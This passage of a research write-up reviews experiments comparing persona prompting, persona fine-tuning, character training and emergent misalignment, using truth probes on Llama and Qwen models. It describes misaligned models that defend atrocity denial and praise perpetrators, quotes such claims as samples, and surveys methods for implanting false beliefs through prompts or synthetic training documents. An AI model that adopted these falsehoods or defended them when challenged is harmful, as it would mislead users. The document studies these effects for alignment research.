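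They gave Llama 3.3 70B each character in four ways. First, they wrote a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge. Second, they used the biographical-facts method, with up to 32 facts in the context window. Third, in what I will call persona fine-tuning, they trained a LoRA adapter on 300 answers written in character. Fourth, they used Open Character Training, a more thorough method (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025).

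Open Character Training has three stages:

1. Researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A second model answers questions while following the constitution. Preference training then teaches the model to favor those answers over its own.
3. The trained model writes about itself and holds conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on 12,000 of these texts.

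The training aims to change how the assistant behaves when nobody has asked it to play a part. Maiya and colleagues tested this by telling models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models given a character through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while models that had the full training kept the character more often on average.

For comparison, Sturgeon's team fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice, producing a model with a 6% misalignment rate. They scored it on false claims in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial to wrong capital cities.

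They also tested behavior, using methods adapted from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). In both tests, they write a false claim into the model's own reply. In one, the user then says that many experts disagree and asks whether the model is sure, and a judge model decides whether the tested model defends the claim. In the other, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim, and the judge decides whether the tested model reasons from it.

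### Similar behavior, different depth

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Lift toward "true" | False claims defended | False claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned Darwin asserted that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, he stayed in character but withdrew the claim, saying he was no physicist and should not have sounded so certain. The misaligned model asserted that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities was a reasonable logistical decision, and it repeated the claim almost word for word when challenged.

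Like persona fine-tuning, system prompts and biographical facts changed what the model said but had little effect on its truth scores. With these methods, the model defended the character's false claims even less often than after fine-tuning. The resemblance is clearest when scores are in the probe's raw units. Every method lowered the scores of statements in general, but the scores of the character's own false beliefs fell less than those of false claims the character would reject. At layer 56, the difference was 0.86 for system prompts and 0.93 for persona fine-tuning.

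Persona fine-tuning and fine-tuning on bad medical advice both change a model's weights, but persona fine-tuning affects the model's representation of truth much as a prompt does, while fine-tuning on bad medical advice has a much larger effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black hypothesize that persona fine-tuning points the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment changes what the model treats as true.

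The team tested the fine-tuned characters with the character's system prompt still in place, so the results for persona fine-tuning combine a prompted shift with a trained one and are more likely to resemble the results of prompting. The biographical facts are also a weak comparison. Even with 32 of them, the model took on the character's identity only about half the time, so it could hardly have adopted the character's beliefs every time.

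The facts' effect was also less specific to each character than the main comparison suggests. When the team replaced a character's facts with facts about the other characters, Llama still showed about three quarters of the gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods, so much of the effect may come from reading about historical people in general. In Qwen 3 8B, only the matching facts produced a positive gap.

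### The truth direction after training

The truth direction seems to change much less under persona fine-tuning than under training that produces emergent misalignment. After persona fine-tuning, the new probe had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original. After emergent misalignment, the similarity was 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees.

But the first figure comes from layer 30 and the second from layer 56. At layer 56, the persona fine-tunes averaged 0.82, so the contrast remains but is smaller. Character training averaged 0.40 there, so it rotated the direction further than emergent misalignment did, yet it changed the truth scores less. A rotated truth direction is therefore not a reliable sign of a changed worldview.

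Measurements at layer 30 are doubtful. Sturgeon's team trained the probe on plain text but applied it to statements in chat format. At layers 24 to 30 of Llama, the probe did no better than chance at separating true statements from false ones in that format. At layer 56, it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time. The lift of +0.124 for character training, which is the rise in the character's false beliefs minus the rise in the false claims the character would reject, also comes from layer 30. At layer 56, the lift was +0.201, so the conclusion that character training falls between the other two methods still holds.

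### Objections the team tested

Emergent misalignment seems to go deeper than a trained persona, and its larger training sets don't explain the difference in behavior. The team trained a model on the character of Ada Lovelace, the 19th-century mathematician, with the same settings and number of examples as the misaligned models. With 7,049 examples, the lift in Llama was +0.17 for Lovelace and +0.44 for misalignment. The Lovelace model defended its false claims 3% of the time and the misaligned model 46%. With 4,000 examples, the gap was as clear in Llama, but in Qwen 3 8B neither lift was far from zero. The size of the lift is less certain, because the main experiment gave +0.28 for the same number of examples of bad medical advice.

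Training on bad medical advice might also teach a model that false statements are true, since most of the advice is false. To check this, the team trained Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, which states no facts about the world. Denials of historical atrocities still had the largest lift, +0.23, compared with +0.41 after bad medical advice. The insecure-code model was barely misaligned, at 1.3%. Its scores also fell by 0.36 on claims that AI should dominate humans, which would be surprising if it had adopted a villain's worldview.

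The third objection is that retraining the probe might create the lift. Scoring the misaligned Llama with the original probe and scale increased the lift on atrocity denial from +0.29 to +0.48, so the emergent misalignment finding doesn't depend on retraining.

The choice of probe matters far more for character training. At layer 56, the gap was +0.20 with a new probe, +0.04 with the original probe, and +0.39 when the team kept the original direction but recalculated the scale on the trained model. These figures support quite different conclusions about how deep the change is. The team attributes the +0.04 figure to calibration.

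### Objections that remain

The lifts in the table come from different sets of statements. For the characters, the statements cover outdated science and other beliefs of their time. For emergent misalignment, the +0.28 is the average of the two categories with the largest lifts of the 13, denial of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The average over all 13 is about +0.11 in Llama and +0.04 in Qwen 3 8B, and the Qwen figure is no higher than the lift from Qwen's persona fine-tuning. These averages understate the effect because they include harmless control statements, which shouldn't move, but the +0.28 alone makes the shift look broader than it is. The team doesn't report scoring the misaligned model on statements about the aether, or a fine-tuned Darwin on statements about atrocities.

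The two kinds of statement also differ in how closely they resemble the plain facts used to train the probe. "Hitler was a visionary leader" is partly a value judgment, so a higher score for it may reflect approval instead of a changed belief about history.

The behavioral results for emergent misalignment are even less specific. Misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including the harmless factual controls, where the truth scores had hardly moved. Across categories, the lift did not significantly predict how often a model defended a claim. Sturgeon, Africa and Black describe this as general rigidity rather than a sign of misalignment in particular. Stubbornness alone doesn't explain the results, since the misaligned Llama defended its falsehoods 56% of the time and ordinary true claims only 35%. Still, a model can defend a claim, such as a wrong capital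 city, that it represents as false, so defending a claim doesn't show that the model has acquired a new worldview.

Character training is a better example of that. Trained characters defended their own false beliefs 62% of the time, compared with 13.5% for false claims the character would reject. They also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

Sturgeon's team acknowledges that its probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that irrelevant text can shift a statement's position along a truth direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that if the expected answer always follows from the true one in the data used to fit a probe, the probe can't distinguish the two. It can then fail later even though the truth is still readable from the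 activations. Sturgeon's team did find some evidence that its probe measures more than plausibility. In the persona fine-tunes, a statement's score predicted whether the model would defend it, as did the change in score, but the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.15, respectively).

The experiment also has no condition with harmful examples in the prompt. It covers harmless characters in prompts, harmless characters in training and harmful advice in training, so emergent misalignment differs from the prompted personas in both content and method. Afonin's and Liu's teams found that reckless examples in a prompt can make some models misaligned. The same probe could show whether a model misaligned in this way also scores atrocity denial as more true. If it did, the harmful content would be responsible for the larger shift, whether it came from the prompt or from training.

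### Prompts that do move truth scores

Other experiments show that a prompt alone can greatly change truth scores. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed prewritten conversations to Gemma 3 27B as though the model had taken part in them. In one, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. They then asked yes-or-no questions and measured how the model represented each possible answer along a direction for factuality.

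Before the conversation, the factual answers scored higher than the false ones. Afterward, the false answers about chakras scored higher, while the factual answers to general science questions stayed ahead. When the model played both sides of a debate about whether it was conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as it changed roles. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, so the content alone doesn't explain the shifts.

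Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is adapting its representations to a role, and they don't think its underlying knowledge has changed. The same caution applies to Sturgeon's results, because if role-play can flip a truth score, a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has stopped playing a part. The two studies disagree about how much prompting changes the representation of truth, perhaps because Lampinen and colleagues asked about what the assistant had just claimed, whereas a system prompt about Darwin never mentions most of the statements that Sturgeon's team tested.

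A prompt can also assert a false fact directly. Slocum and colleagues wrote system prompts to convince Llama 3.3 70B of false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. A standard truth probe then mostly scored the false version as true and the true version as false. Even so, the prompted model often gave up the claim when a second model argued against it. Models fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents that took the claim for granted usually held on to it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge.

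Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training can change how a model treats its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact placed in a marked part of the prompt, then tested it with new false facts in the prompt. The original model usually attributed such a fact to the prompt, and decoding its middle layers produced words such as "false" and "wrong". In the fine-tuned model, these words were about as rare as for a true fact. On simple questions, it acted on 86% of the new facts without citing the prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. It still abandoned the facts more often when challenged than a model trained on the facts themselves. Since the original and fine-tuned models received the same prompts, how deeply a model takes in a prompted claim depends partly on its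 earlier training.

### Training that leaves the truth in place

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a belief tied to a character, producing something close to role-play. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. When the belief was a harmless error about biochemistry, the model sometimes acted as though it were true, and did so more often when its system prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude. When the same documents were in the context window instead, the model reported that Qwen3 held the belief but didn't adopt it. The effect of training was much weaker when the error was harmful, such as a claim that a toxic chemical is safe.

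*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a forum post, argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. It suggests testing harmful beliefs, which a model may refuse to role-play. By that standard, the misaligned model's defense of Pol Pot is better evidence of belief than the Darwin persona's defense of the aether, but a misaligned model might be less likely to refuse such role-play.

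*Knowingly Wrong* casts doubt on the idea that misalignment comes from a changed view of the facts. It trained Qwen3.6-27B on single false facts, using two sets of answers for each. One set came from a model instructed to assert the fact and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model that had read a detailed description of a world where the fact was true, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Among the models trained on the first set, those that still represented the true fact most strongly were the most misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96.

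So a model may become misaligned by asserting what it represents as false. Sturgeon's team found that misaligned models score harmful falsehoods as more true, which seems to conflict with this. Both could hold, because the first result concerns the fact used in training and the second concerns claims about atrocities that the training never mentioned. Neither study made both measurements on the same models.

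### One persona direction, different effects on truth

*Knowingly Wrong* also projected both versions of the training data onto eight persona vectors, using the original model. The two versions scored about the same on every trait, including evil, but training on them led to different amounts of misalignment and different truth scores. The projections describe the data, not the trained models, but they suggest that a persona direction and the representation of truth can vary separately.

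This would reconcile Sturgeon's results with the evidence for a shared direction. As an invented example, suppose the first coordinate of a shift measures movement along a villain direction and the second measures how far harmful claims move toward "true". A villain prompt shifts the model by (3, 0) and fine-tuning shifts it by (3, 1). The cosine between the two shifts is 0.95, and removing the villain direction would weaken the villainous behavior in both cases. But only fine-tuning has changed what the model represents as true, and removing the villain direction would not undo that change.

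The Assistant's own features may explain such a difference. In Danilov's experiments, prompted personas kept many of these features, while training on bad advice weakened them. A prompted villain may therefore still draw on the Assistant's view of the facts, just as the fine-tuned Darwin could fall back on modern physics. The persona selection model would then need amending, because the same character could have different beliefs depending on whether the Assistant is playing it or has been replaced by it.

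Sturgeon, Africa and Black didn't measure a persona direction, so their data can't test whether the change in truth scores follows from the persona. Nadaf's injection experiment, in which adding a persona direction derived from system prompts made an unmodified model broadly misaligned, could be extended to test this. A truth probe could score claims about atrocities while the direction is active. If the scores rose as much as they do after fine-tuning, that would mean the change follows from the persona. If the model became just as misaligned but its truth scores didn't change, fine-tuning must change them in some other way.
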